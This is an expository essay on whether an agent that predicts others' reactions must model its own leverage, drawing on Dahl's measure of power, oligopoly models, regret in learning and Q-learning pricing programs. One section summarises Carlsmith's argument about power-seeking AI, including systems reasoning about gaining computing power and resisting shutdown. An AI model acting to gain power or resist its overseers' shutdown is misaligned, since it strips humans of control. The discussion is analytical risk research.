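# Why predicting other actors' responses entails modeling one's own leverage over them

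## The claim and three things it could mean

Many decisions depend on how other people will react to them. A union weighs how an employer will answer a strike threat, and a tax office allows for the fact that people file more carefully when they expect an audit. In game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, a good decision-maker has to get others' reactions right. One argument about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) makes the stronger claim that an agent able to predict how others will respond to its moves already has a model of its own leverage over them. It would follow that any AI system competent at selling, bargaining or campaigning must understand influence and power, whether or not its makers intended that. How much of this follows depends on what "a model of its own leverage" means. The phrase has at least three possible meanings, some much stronger than others.

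### Forecasts and reactions

Suppose a bakery sells 100 loaves a day at $4 each. A loaf costs $2 to make, so the bakery earns $200 a day. Its owner is thinking of cutting the price to $3.50. A rival across the street also charges $4 and has not changed its price for a year. If the rival stays at $4, the bakery will sell 160 loaves a day and earn $240. If the rival matches the cut, the bakery will sell only 110 and earn $165.

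Based on the past year's prices, the owner expects the rival to charge $4 tomorrow, in which case cutting her own price would bring in an extra $40 a day. But she did nothing that year for the rival to react to, so the forecast is reliable only if she doesn't act on it. She needs to know what the rival will charge if she cuts. If there is an 80% chance that the rival matches her cut, cutting earns 0.2 × $240 + 0.8 × $165 = $180 a day on average. That is $20 less than she earns now, so she should leave her price alone.

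"The rival will charge $4 tomorrow" is an unconditional prediction. "If the bakery cuts, the rival will probably cut too" is conditional on the predictor's own move. Let *a* be the owner's move, *r* the rival's, and *u(a, r)* the owner's earnings. With an unconditional prediction, she picks the *a* that maximizes Σ P(*r*) *u(a, r)*, summed over the rival's possible moves. With a conditional prediction, she replaces P(*r*) with P(*r* | *a*), the probability of each reaction if she chooses *a*. The two procedures often lead to the same choice. The bakery's cut pays whenever the chance of a match is below 8 in 15, or about 53%, and in that case an owner who never considered her rival would also choose correctly. A good choice is therefore weak evidence that anyone predicted a reaction.

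Economists have a compact way of separating the two kinds of knowledge. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, consider a decision X₀, an outcome Y and a payoff π that depends on both, and split the effect of changing the decision into two terms:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct effect of the decision on the payoff. It depends on the level of Y, so calculating it requires a forecast of Y. The factor ∂Y/∂X₀ is the effect of the decision on the outcome Y, and estimating it requires causal knowledge. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and a forecast of rain is enough. A rain dance has no value apart from the rain it might bring, so only ∂Y/∂X₀ matters. The bakery's price cut reduces the margin on every loaf whatever the rival does, and it also affects how the rival responds.

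Records of past behavior can support good forecasts and still give a badly wrong estimate of ∂Y/∂X₀. Hotel managers raise prices when demand is high, so high prices go with high sales in the data, a pattern that *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* describes as widely documented. A program that had learned only this pattern could forecast tonight's occupancy quite well from tonight's price, but it would be wrong about what happens when a manager raises the price on a quiet Tuesday. In *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*, the economist Susan Athey (2017) similarly distinguishes finding the people most at risk from finding those an intervention would help most. The second is a question about causes, and answering it may take a randomized experiment or an accident of history that works like one. An agent that has only watched others, without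 trying different moves on them or learning from someone who has, may lack the information needed for a conditional prediction.

### Leverage and Dahl's measure of power

An actor's *best response* is the choice with the highest expected payoff, given what it believes the others will do. If the others have already chosen their moves, or won't see the actor's move in time to adjust, the actor can find its best response from an unconditional forecast. If they move afterwards, it needs their *response function*, which gives what another actor will do for each move the first might make. The rival bakery's response function is $4 if the owner holds her price and an 80% chance of $3.50 if she cuts. *Leverage* is the difference an actor's available moves make to what another actor does, can do or gains by doing.

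We can sometimes write down a response function explicitly. When the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G) switched to a policy known as value pricing, its competitors and retailers had to decide how to respond. *Predicting Competitive Response to a Major Policy Change* uses demand estimates from before the switch in a model that takes P&G's move as given and has a national-brand competitor and a retailer choose their best prices and promotions in reply. The model, which covers only these reactions to P&G's move, had significant power to predict what the firms actually did.

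In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, turned the everyday idea of power into a subtraction. A has power over B, in his account, insofar as A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, although every one of them complies, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who makes traffic turn where it would have gone straight on does have power. Dahl then supposes that B does some act *x* with probability p₁ if A makes a certain move and with probability p₂ if A does not. The amount of A's power is

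M = p₁ − p₂

If the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes when the President appeals for it on television and a 0.1 chance when he does not, then M is 0.3. Dahl also imagines a student, Jones, whose chance of reading a certain book over the holidays is 1 in 100 whether or not his teacher politely suggests it, so the suggestion gives the teacher no power. A threat to fail Jones raises the chance to 99 in 100, so M is 0.98.

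Since p₁ and p₂ are two values of B's response function, anyone who knows that function can work out M by subtraction. The bakery owner's M over her rival's price cut is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. By Dahl's measure she has a good deal of power over the rival, even though she doesn't want this effect, because the measure also counts effects that A doesn't want. Dahl allows for negative power, as when a father's request that his son stay home and mow the lawn reliably makes the boy go swimming. William Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, added that such a father can still get his way by ordering the opposite of what he wants, provided he is aware of the boy's spite. The father has the same leverage over his son whether or not he knows about it, so an actor can have leverage without modeling it.

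An actor can also predict others well without having any leverage over them. Dahl describes a "chameleon" senator who takes no position before a vote, guesses how the majority will go and votes that way. If he guesses perfectly, his voting record looks like that of the most influential senator, because the Senate passes whatever he votes for. But he influences nobody, so his M is zero even though his unconditional predictions are perfect.

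### Strategic awareness

In the argument about AI risk, "power" means something broader than Dahl's relation between two actors. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) examined the worry that AI systems might seek power over people and eventually disempower humanity. He uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives. His argument concerns systems that use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Such a system has what he calls *strategic awareness* if its models are broad, informed and sophisticated enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and maintaining different forms of power over humans and the real-world environment.

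As a rough test of strategic awareness, Carlsmith asks whether a system could say, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it gained more computing power and what would happen if it resisted people's attempts to switch it off. Fluent answers are not enough, because the system must also use the models behind them when it plans. Those models can take any form inside the machine, as long as they are close enough to the real thing to justify the same predictions of behavior. Strategic awareness comes in degrees, and a system can plan very well without it. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, plans with models that cover only the game.

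Carlsmith expects such systems mainly because they would be useful. People will want AI to help them achieve business, military and political objectives. Strategic awareness is close to a basic capacity to understand what is going on, deal with other agents and see the available routes to a goal. Sophisticated planning in these fields includes, in his words, "recognizing and using available levers of real-world power." He therefore expects incentives to build systems whose world models can support such planning.

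Carlsmith gives less weight to two other routes. The most efficient way to automate many tasks may be to train one system with a broad picture of the world, and broad world models may also arise as an unplanned byproduct of training for something else. He notes that training on large amounts of internet text is a poor way to keep a system ignorant of its own strategic situation. This complicates any test, because a language model deployed as a sales agent might answer both of his questions well because it has read about computers and off switches, not because of anything to do with selling. We can infer this knowledge from competence at a task only if the task itself requires it.

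Carlsmith is cautious about that demand. Among the tasks that do not seem to require planning and strategic awareness, "at least at current levels of performance," he lists translating languages, classifying proteins and "predicting human responses." He also says that arguing from the capacities humans use for a task to the capacities AI systems will need for it has a quite poor track record. He observes that one might have expected driving to require a broad understanding of what is going on, but the self-driving cars of the time had little of it. His caution about human responses dates from 2021, was tied to the performance of the day, and left open what methods would emerge under much heavier optimization. It does establish that some useful prediction of human responses is possible without strategic awareness.

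One of Carlsmith's examples shows why it matters what counts as "the agent." A company automates its chief executive's long-term planning with separate systems. One predicts how a plan would affect earnings, one generates plans that should score well, one predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and another breaks the chosen plan into tasks. The system that predicts the judges' verdicts is predicting human responses, but it doesn't need to model power. Yet he thinks the combined system has strategic awareness with respect to the company's earnings. A finding about a component may therefore not hold for the whole, or vice versa.

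### The inference step by step

Carlsmith concludes that people who want these tasks done well will have an incentive to build strategically aware systems. The inference examined here is stronger, because it goes from a system's competence at the task to a conclusion about what the system contains. The full argument is as follows.

1. The task involves actors who react to what the agent does, such as customers, competitors, voters or the other side in a negotiation.
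2. The payoff of each available move therefore depends on the reaction it would bring.
3. Which move is best therefore depends on the other actors' response functions.
4. An agent that reliably chooses well must predict those responses, move by move.
5. The difference between the predicted responses to two of the agent's own moves is its leverage over the other actor, which is power in Dahl's sense.
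6. The agent therefore models its own power over others.
7. An agent that models its power over others also knows, or will easily come to know, what gaining and keeping power would bring about in general. It has strategic awareness.

The opening steps describe the decision problem, and they are sound when other actors' reactions are large enough to change which move is best. If the rival bakery matched only one price cut in ten, the owner could safely ignore its response function.

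Step 4 moves from a claim about the problem to a claim about the agent, and this inference has a gap. The bakery might have a rule of never cutting the price of bread, inherited from a previous owner who lost money learning it. The rule gives the right choice because of how the rival behaves, yet the present owner may have no idea what the rival would do. A defender of the inference can fairly reply that such a rule fails as soon as the rival changes hands, and that an agent which keeps choosing well against unfamiliar or changing counterparts must have more than a rule. But the inference then depends on how varied the task is and how quickly the agent has to adapt, so it no longer covers every competent system.

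The step from predicted responses to leverage is much less likely to fail. An agent that can predict what a rival would do after each of two moves has all the information it needs to work out how its choice between them would influence the rival. It may never work this out, since it can simply compare the payoffs it expects.

The move from leverage over particular actors to power in general has the weakest support, and Dahl's own work gives reasons for doubt. He measures power only over particular respondents and for particular responses, and he says there is no satisfying way to combine these measures into a single scale. He can get ten students to attend an examination they would rather skip, and the New Haven police can keep about half the students who park near his office from overstaying the legal limit. Dahl thinks we can't say whether he or the police have more power unless we are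 ready to treat the two relationships as comparable. He also criticizes a study of a Southern city that asked the city's leaders, in general terms, whom they would choose to decide on a project before the community. The answers suggested a small group on top, but the researchers had not asked separately about taxes, schools and new industry, so nobody could tell whether the same people were powerful in all three.

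Riker compared Dahl's formula with four rival definitions, counted at least four distinct meanings of power, and doubted that a more general definition would unite them. For the sociologist Georg Karlsson, A's power over B is the gap between the best and the worst reward that A can bring about for B. For the political scientist James March, influence is the ability to restrict which outcomes occur. One can rise while the other falls, Riker observed, because others may form coalitions against an actor who is able to punish them. A strategically aware planner would have to foresee such coalitions, which a response function for one customer or one competitor does not include.

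### Three readings

The conclusion that a competent agent "models its leverage" can therefore be true in a weak sense and false in a strong one.

The weakest reading of the claim is only that the agent shows *responsive behavior*, which means that it behaves in a way that suits others' reactions, whatever goes on inside it. A baker who tries a different price each month for two months, then keeps the one that earned more, can arrive at a price that suits her rival's reactions without knowing that she has a rival. Software can do the same. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of programs that predict one another, mentions methods by which agents learn to coordinate without constructing models of each other. An experimenter can test for responsive behavior without looking inside the agent, by changing only how the counterparts react, allowing time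 for learning, and checking whether the agent's choices shift in the direction that the new reactions favor. High profits against a single, unchanging opponent would not be enough evidence, since a fixed habit could produce them.

A *local response model* is an internal representation of how particular actors react to particular moves in one setting. A model of another actor need not be a response model. Albrecht and Stone define a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the observed history and returns a prediction, for instance of the agent's next action, goals or type. One of their early examples is fictitious play, a method from 1951 in which each player treats the frequencies of an opponent's past moves as the opponent's strategy. This method models the opponent but leaves out how the opponent reacts to the player. A model becomes a response model only when its prediction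 varies, for the right reason, with the modeler's own move.

To show that an agent has a local response model, a researcher needs signs that the agent consults one. One sign is that the agent correctly predicts the response to a move it has never tried. Another is that it adjusts quickly to news about its counterpart. If a baker with a response model is told that the rival bakery's new owner matches every price cut, she drops her planned cut that afternoon, while a baker who goes only by past earnings has to lose money first. With software, a researcher can sometimes also alter the internal state that seems to encode the counterpart's reaction and see whether the agent's choice changes to match. Failure in some other setting would not count against the finding. The P&G model is still a response model, even though it would be useless in a wage negotiation.

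On the strongest reading, the system must have a *general model of power*, meaning knowledge it can use in planning about what gaining or losing power would lead to across settings, including power over its own overseers. This is close to Carlsmith's strategic awareness, and his argument about risk depends on it, because a model that covers only customers and competitors does not include an off switch or the people who control it. Evidence for this reading would be a system that recognizes sources of power it did not encounter in its task, such as money, information or control of its own hardware, predicts how people would react if it acquired them, and changes its plans when those predictions change. Asking the system about power provides little evidence, because a system trained on human writing may answer well without using that knowledge. Even if a system has the general model, showing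 that competence at the original task requires it takes a further comparison, for example with systems that perform equally well without it.

None of the three readings implies that the agent wants power. Dahl's measure does not depend on what A intends, and the bakery owner in the example uses her knowledge of her leverage to avoid exerting it. Even a system with a full general model of power could use it to avoid gaining influence that its designers had not granted. Carlsmith includes strategic awareness in his description of the systems people might build. His claim that some of them would seek power in unintended ways is a separate, later premise, based on problems with their objectives.

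## Two firms choosing how much to produce

An agent needs to know how a rival will react only if the rival gets a chance to react. A market with two sellers shows the difference with very little mathematics. In 1838 the French mathematician Antoine Cournot imagined two firms selling the same spring water, which costs them nothing to produce. Each firm decides how much to sell, and the more they sell between them, the lower the price. Suppose the price in dollars is 120 minus their total output. If firm 1 sells q₁ units and firm 2 sells q₂, firm 1 earns

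π₁ = q₁ × (120 − q₁ − q₂)

### Choosing at the same time

Suppose that each firm has to choose its output before it can see the other's. Firm 1 then treats q₂ as a fixed number. If it sells one more unit, it gains the price of that unit, 120 − q₁ − q₂, but it also lowers the price of the q₁ units it was already selling by a dollar each. Its profit is highest when the gain equals the loss, so that 120 − q₁ − q₂ = q₁, or

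q₁ = 60 − q₂/2

Firm 2 faces the same problem, so q₂ = 60 − q₁/2. Both equations hold only when each firm sells 40 units. The price is then $40 and each firm earns $1,600. Neither can gain by changing only its own output. If firm 1 sold 41 units, the price would fall to $39 and the firm would earn $1,599. Economists call a pair of choices that are best responses to each other a Nash equilibrium.

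Firm 1 needs an accurate forecast of firm 2's output to arrive at 40, and it can get one from experience. Suppose both firms start at 60 units and each year choose the best output against what the other sold the year before. Each firm's output goes from 60 to 30, 45, 37.5 and 41.25, and eventually settles at 40, although neither firm considers how its own choice affects the other's.

A firm with no such experience might have to put itself in its rival's place. The formula q₂ = 60 − q₁/2 gives firm 2's best output for each output it *expects* from firm 1, so it isn't firm 2's actual response function, though it looks like one. If firm 1 secretly sells 60 units instead of 40, firm 2 still sells 40 because it can't see the change. Firm 2's actual response function is flat, and firm 1 has zero power over its output in Dahl's sense.

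By selling 60 units while firm 2 sells 40, firm 1 would push the price down to $20 and cut firm 2's earnings from $1,600 to $800. This power over firm 2's earnings is leverage too, but firm 1 can find its best output without calculating it, because its own profit doesn't depend on what firm 2 earns.

Choosing well against a rival therefore doesn't always require a firm to model its own leverage. Such a model is more plausibly needed when the rival can see the firm's move and respond, when the two firms compete repeatedly, or when the firm can use a commitment or a message to change what the rival expects.

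### Moving first

The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg analyzed a market in 1934 in which one firm, the leader, chooses before the other. Firm 2, the follower, now sees q₁ and sells 60 − q₁/2 units in reply. Firm 1 can put this reply into its own profit:

π₁ = q₁ × (120 − q₁ − (60 − q₁/2)) = q₁ × (60 − q₁/2)

This is highest at q₁ = 60. Firm 2 then sells 30, the price is $30, and the two earn $1,800 and $900.

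The leader earns $200 more than it would if both moved at once, and the whole gain depends on anticipating that the follower will cut half a unit for each unit the leader adds. Total output then rises by only half a unit, and the price falls by 50 cents instead of a dollar. At 40 units each, one more unit would bring the leader about $40 and cost it about 40 × $0.50 = $20 on the units it already sells. It should expand until the two amounts are equal, which happens at 60 units and a price of $30. A leader that expected its rival to stay at 40 regardless would also choose 40 and would earn $1,600 despite moving first.

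Knowing how firm 2 would respond helps firm 1 only if firm 1 moves first and firm 2 sees its choice. If firm 1 sells 60 units and firm 2, unaware of this, sells 40, firm 1 earns only $1,200. Firm 1's output must also be hard to reverse. Once firm 2 has settled on 30 units, firm 1 would do better to cut back to 45 and earn $2,025. If firm 2 foresees that cutback, it has no reason to go down to 30. Firm 1 therefore needs a commitment, such as a sales contract that firm 2 can read and firm 1 can't escape. Regulators who announce an inspection policy in advance can gain in a similar way.

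Repetition can also give a firm leverage. Suppose firm 2 always chooses its most profitable output given what firm 1 sold last year. If firm 1 raises its output from 40 units to 60 and keeps it there, it earns $1,200 in the first year, $400 less than before. Firm 2 then drops to 30, and firm 1 earns $1,800 every year after that, recovering the loss in two more years. If firm 1 instead kept choosing its best output against firm 2's last output, it would earn $1,600 every year, so the forecasting habit that worked well in the one-shot game now costs it money.

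In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) describe the leader's expectation about the follower as an internal model. It is a very small local response model, with one slope that holds for one rival in one market. But a leader that moves first every day may not need even this model, since it could find its best output by trial and error, as the baker did with her prices.

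Chasnov and colleagues' experiments put people and machines in a similar position. Twenty participants moved a mouse or touched a screen to make a black bar as small as possible. The bar's height depended on their own action and on that of a machine, which they couldn't see. The machine adjusted its action to lower a score of its own. When it adjusted slowly, people's choices settled near the Nash equilibrium. When it adjusted very fast, they settled near the choice of a Stackelberg leader, which benefited the participants. People had somehow taken the machine's reaction into account, because players who adjusted as if its action were fixed would have stayed at the Nash equilibrium. The experiment doesn't show whether they were aware of a counterpart or found the smallest bar by trial and error.

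In two further experiments, again with 20 people each, the machine adjusted its *policy*, the rule that turned a person's action into its own. One version estimated how people responded by comparing pairs of trials, then chose the best policy given that estimate. People adapted to the new policy, the machine estimated again, and over several repetitions the outcome got better for the people and worse for the machine. The other version made no such estimate. It tried two slightly different policies, measured which gave it the better result, and moved in that direction. This machine steered people to the outcome that was best for itself. It probably did better because the results it measured already included people's adaptation to its policy, while the other machine's estimate treated their way of responding as fixed. At least in this small game, the machine that explicitly modeled people's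 responses exerted less leverage than the one that didn't.

### Conjectural variation

Economists have a parameter that covers all these cases. Arthur Bowley introduced the idea in 1924, and it is now known as *conjectural variation*. It is the change in a rival's output that a firm expects for each unit it adds to its own. RBB Economics' *Conjectural Variations and Competition Policy* (2011), a report for the UK Office of Fair Trading, gives the example of a firm that plans to cut output by 100 units and expects its rival to add 60. Its conjecture is −0.6. With *v* for the conjecture, firm 1's condition for the best output becomes

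120 − q₁ − q₂ = (1 + *v*) × q₁

The left side is the price, and the right side is what firm 1 expects to lose on its existing sales by adding a unit. If both firms hold the same conjecture, each sells 120/(3 + *v*) units.

| Conjecture of both firms | Output of each | Price | Earnings of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1: the rival will cancel out any change | 60 | $0 | $0 |
| −½: the rival will offset half of it | 48 | $24 | $1,152 |
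| 0: the rival won't react | 40 | $40 | $1,600 |
| +1: the rival will match it | 30 | $60 | $1,800 |

A conjecture of zero gives Cournot's result. With +1 the firms behave like a cartel, because neither sees any advantage in expanding if the other will follow. With −1 they compete until the price equals the cost of production, which is zero here. Stackelberg's result comes from giving the leader a conjecture of −½ and the follower zero. *Conjectural Variation* (Rasmusen 1999) applies the scale to Britain as a small oil producer facing the OPEC cartel. A conjecture of −1 means that Britain expects OPEC to cut its output by one barrel for each extra British barrel, while a conjecture of 10 means that it expects OPEC to add ten.

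Rasmusen also explains why many game theorists dislike the idea. The firms in the table choose at the same time, so neither can react to the other, yet each expects a reaction. That expectation comes from outside the model. In the −½ row, each firm acts as if it were a Stackelberg leader whose rival would follow. Both are wrong, and each earns $448 less than if it had expected no reaction. Game theorists object that the parameter implies a sequence of moves in a game that has none. RBB Economics calls this feature "theoretically awkward" and asks why, if rivals do respond to each other over time, economists shouldn't study that process directly.

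Defenders reply that the parameter conveniently summarizes a process that would be much harder to model in full. *A Dynamic Theory of Conjectural Variations* (Dockner, 1992) gives this some theoretical support. It analyzes two firms that compete indefinitely and pay a cost whenever they adjust their output. Their steady state matches a one-shot equilibrium in which the firms hold particular conjectures. With linear demand and quadratic costs, those conjectures are negative, and their size depends on how much the firms discount the future. But other dynamic models yield zero or positive conjectures, so RBB Economics concludes that the literature offers no guidance on what a typical conjecture should be.

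The defense works for economists who want to summarize a market, but it makes the parameter poor evidence of what a firm knows. RBB Economics describes how analysts estimate firms' conduct from prices, costs and the sensitivity of demand, without asking anyone what they expect. The estimate shows that firms act *as if* they held a certain conjecture. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions on demand, sellers can converge to prices that fit such a conjecture even when their pricing programs never consider rivals' reactions.

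Firms with very different beliefs about their leverage can also produce nearly the same amount. Suppose the spring-water market is a thousand times larger, so that the price is 120 minus one-thousandth of total output, and 2,000 firms share it. A firm that adds a unit now lowers the price by a tenth of a cent. If every firm expects no reaction from the others, each sells about 60 units at a price of about 6 cents. Each firm's output is almost the same as in the table's top row, where two large firms each expect the other to cancel out any change. Rasmusen warns against confusing the two situations. A firm in the large market correctly believes that its choice barely affects the price, while a firm in the top row believes that it can push its rival's output down one for one.

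### Learning against an opponent that reacts

The table's cartel outcome is hard to sustain. Suppose the two firms agree to sell 30 units each. If one cheats and sells 40, it earns $2,000 and the other earns $1,500. If both cheat, each is back to earning $1,600. Each firm earns more by cheating whatever the other does, but if both cheat, both earn less than if they had kept the agreement. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the version most often used in studies of learning, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing.

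A player meets the same opponent for 100 rounds. The opponent uses *tit-for-tat*, cooperating in the first round and then copying the player's previous move. A player who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. A player who always cooperates gets 300.

Learning theorists measure performance by *regret*, the gap between what a player earned and what the best fixed action would have earned. They disagree about what to hold constant in the comparison. Let aₜ be the player's move in round *t*, and let uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the payoff in that round, which may depend on the player's earlier moves because the opponent may have reacted to them. Over T rounds,

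external regret = maxₐ Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

policy regret = maxₐ Σ uₜ(a, …, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

External regret, the standard measure, changes the player's move in each round but keeps the opponent's moves fixed. Tit-for-tat cooperated once and defected 99 times against the player who always defected. Defecting was the best reply to each of those moves, so the player's external regret is zero. Policy regret also includes how the opponent would have responded if the player had used the other action from the start. Cooperating throughout would have earned the player 300 points instead of 104, so the policy regret is 196. Both measures use expected payoffs if the player randomizes.

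External regret gives an even stranger result for the player who always cooperates. This player earned 300 points against tit-for-tat, which cooperated in all 100 rounds. Defecting against those same moves would have earned 500, so the player's external regret is 200. By that measure, the player who earned 104 points did better than this one.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) introduced policy regret to fix this problem in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. They point out that external regret compares the player with an impossible situation, in which the player makes one series of moves but the opponent reacts to another. A firm makes the same error if it decides whether to cut its price by assuming that its rival's forecast price won't change in response. If the opponent never reacts, the two measures agree.

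They also proved that no learning method can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent that reacts. Any player makes some move *y* in the first round with a probability *p* above zero. Suppose the opponent reacts so that the player loses nothing in the first round, then loses one point in every later round if it opened with *y* and nothing otherwise. Over T rounds the expected loss is *p* × (T − 1), and sticking to any other move from the start would have avoided it. If the player chooses its first move by a coin flip and plays 101 rounds, its policy regret is 50. Its external regret is zero, because its moves after the first round don't affect its losses. The player can't learn to avoid these losses, because they depend only on its first move, which it makes before it has any feedback.

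A system can thus be competent only against limited kinds of opponents that react to it. Even a system that predicts reactions superbly might do badly against an opponent that permanently punishes an opening move. Usually, the limit is on the opponent's memory. If the opponent responds only to the player's last *m* moves, Arora and colleagues show that a simple change to an ordinary learning method is enough. The player repeats each action for a block of rounds longer than *m*, and the method learns only from the average result.

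Against tit-for-tat, with blocks of ten rounds, a cooperative block earns 30 points, or 27 if it follows a defecting one. A defecting block earns at most 14. A learner that compares these totals will soon favor cooperation. When the number of actions is fixed, its policy regret grows no faster than the two-thirds power of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks toward zero. The learner never represents the opponent and doesn't need to know *m*. Low policy regret is a good test of responsive behavior, but it doesn't show that the learner has a local response model.

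A learner can also model its opponent explicitly. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026), the learner estimates both how the environment works and how an opponent with limited memory responds to its policies. Its policy regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, slower than the two-thirds power. This faster learning also depends on the assumption that the opponent's responses change smoothly with the learner's policy.

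Ignoring reactions does less harm when the opponent reacts weakly. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, consider two learners who each barely change their behavior when a few of the other's recent moves are altered. If such learners have low external regret, they also have low policy regret, at least when policy regret counts only reactions to the last few moves. Neither player has much short-term leverage, so treating the other's behavior as fixed is nearly right.

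Over a longer period, a counterpart that adapts can exploit a learner that assumes others don't adapt. In an example from *Robust Learning with Private Information* (Okumura, 2026), an advertiser delegates its bidding to a standard learning program, and the auctioneer sets a minimum price. Suppose a win is worth either $2 or $4 to the advertiser, and the auctioneer doesn't know which. The auctioneer charges $3 for a while. If the program learns to bid, the auctioneer can infer that a win is worth $4 and raises the price to $3.99. If the program learns to stay out, the auctioneer lowers the price to $1.99 and waits for it to return. Either way, the advertiser ends up gaining about a cent per auction. Okumura's remedy is a program that tests whether prices look as if they came from a fixed policy and, if they don't, stops trading for good. An auctioneer that knows about this rule has a reason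 not to exploit what it learns. The rule gives the advertiser leverage, but the program only has to run the test, because Okumura had already worked out how the auctioneer would respond.

### What managers consider

Economic theory shows when a firm would profit from predicting its rivals' reactions, but not whether managers actually try to. For *Reasoning About Competitive Reactions* (Montgomery, Moore and Urbany, 2003), business students interviewed managers who had recently changed a price or introduced a new product. The students didn't know the purpose of the study. In two questions that didn't mention competitors, they asked what the managers had considered before deciding and what the managers would ask themselves if they were considering a similar move today.

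Of 101 usable interviews, 57 were about a pricing decision. In 74% of these, the manager mentioned competitors, usually what they had done or were doing. Only 5%, or about three managers, recalled considering how rivals would react to the new price. The share rose to 18% when the managers imagined making a similar decision again, and some said they regretted not having thought about it the first time. For new products, the share was 2% when managers recalled the decision and 5% when they imagined a similar one.

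Working in markets where rivals seldom react doesn't seem to explain these managers' answers. In the full sample, 44% described reactions in their market as swift and only 14% described them as minimal, and these differences didn't affect the results. To check further, Montgomery and colleagues questioned 47 executives who were running competing firms in Markstrat3, a business simulation in which rivals' actions strongly affect each firm's results. The executives listed the factors they would consider in three decisions. Rivals' reactions came up in 17% of answers about cutting a price, 4% of those about entering a market segment and none of those about raising an advertising budget.

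The researchers then showed the combined results to 96 other experienced managers, most of whom found them plausible. Nearly 90% said the reason was that internal matters such as costs and budgets were more important. The culture of firms, including a preference for things managers can control and justify to colleagues, came up in 81% of answers, and uncertainty about competitors that no amount of research could resolve came up in 58%. Fewer than 13% said information about competitors was hard to get, and a similar share said it was hard to analyze. Only two of the 96 suggested competitors had little effect on each other. These explanations deserve some caution because the managers were looking at a ranking of every factor, with internal factors at the top and rivals' reactions at the bottom, and saying that internal factors matter more comes close to repeating that ranking.

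An unprompted answer shows what a manager thinks of first when explaining a decision, and may leave out other things the manager considered. Someone who says "the market won't bear a lower price" may be drawing on years of watching rivals match price cuts. The higher share for future decisions suggests that some managers could think about reactions but hadn't done so when they set the original price, or didn't remember doing so. A better test, as with the baker, would be whether news about a rival changes their plans.

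The study also didn't measure how well the decisions turned out, so we can't tell from it whether managers who ignored reactions still chose well, as they would have to in a counterexample to the inference. Montgomery and colleagues note that ignoring reactions may be sensible where they are rare, and that other researchers had found that the most common response to a competitor's move was no response. But they also cite an earlier simulation in which managers failed to notice 79% of their competitors' reactions, which hurt their firms' performance.

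## Pricing algorithms that learn without a model of their rivals

A manager may know a good deal about competitors without mentioning them. Researchers can be more certain about what information a simple pricing program has on its competitors, because they can read everything it has stored. Much of the research on programs that learn to set prices uses a method called Q-learning. Two competing Q-learning programs tend to end up charging high prices, although nobody told them to.

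### What a Q-learning program stores

Suppose two sellers each choose from 15 prices between $1.43 and $1.97, and a unit costs $1 to make. In each period, they set prices at the same time and then see what the other charged. A Q-learning seller keeps a table with one row for each pair of prices the two might have charged last period (15 × 15 = 225 rows) and one column for each price it could charge now. Each of the 3,375 cells holds an estimate of the total present and future profit from charging the column's price after the row's prices, then choosing the price with the highest estimate in every later period. Profit counts for 5% less with each period of delay.

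In each period the program goes to the row for the latest prices and usually charges the price with the highest number. It then sees its profit and the rival's new price, and revises the one cell it has just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + 0.95 × highest value in the next row)

The next row corresponds to the two prices just charged. The learning rate α, here 0.15, sets how much weight a new experience gets. Suppose both sellers charged $1.82 last time, and the cell for charging $1.62 now holds 6.50. The program charges $1.62 while the rival stays at $1.82, and it earns $0.37 per potential customer. If the highest number in the next row is 6.20, the experience is worth 0.37 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.26, and the cell falls to 0.85 × 6.50 + 0.15 × 6.26 = 6.46. If the rival tends to answer low prices with low prices, the numbers in that next row will fall over time, and later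 updates will gradually lower this cell too.

The program can't learn about prices it never charges, so it sometimes charges a random price. In a typical setup, the chance of a random price is 67% after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million.

No cell contains a prediction of the rival's next price. The rival's last price helps select the row, and its later prices affect the profits, but the program stores only the total. That number could be the same whether a price cut lost money because the rival retaliated or because customers took the low price as a sign of poor quality. Computer scientists call this *model-free learning* because the program learns from past rewards which actions are profitable, without learning to predict how its environment or other actors will change.

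### High prices and apparent punishment

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues put pairs of these programs into a simulated market and ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and could communicate only through prices. A session ended once neither program's preferred price in any row had changed for 100,000 periods, which usually took several hundred thousand periods or more.

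If each seller in this market chose its best price against the other's in a single round, both would charge about $1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about $1.93. The programs ended up with profits between 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit, depending on how fast they learned and how much they explored. The average was 0.85 in the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

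Economists say sellers collude when they avoid cutting prices because their rivals would punish a cut, so high prices alone don't count as collusion. Calvano and colleagues therefore tested programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish a price cut, and these earned only slightly more than competitive profits. Programs that gave little weight to the future also earned much less.

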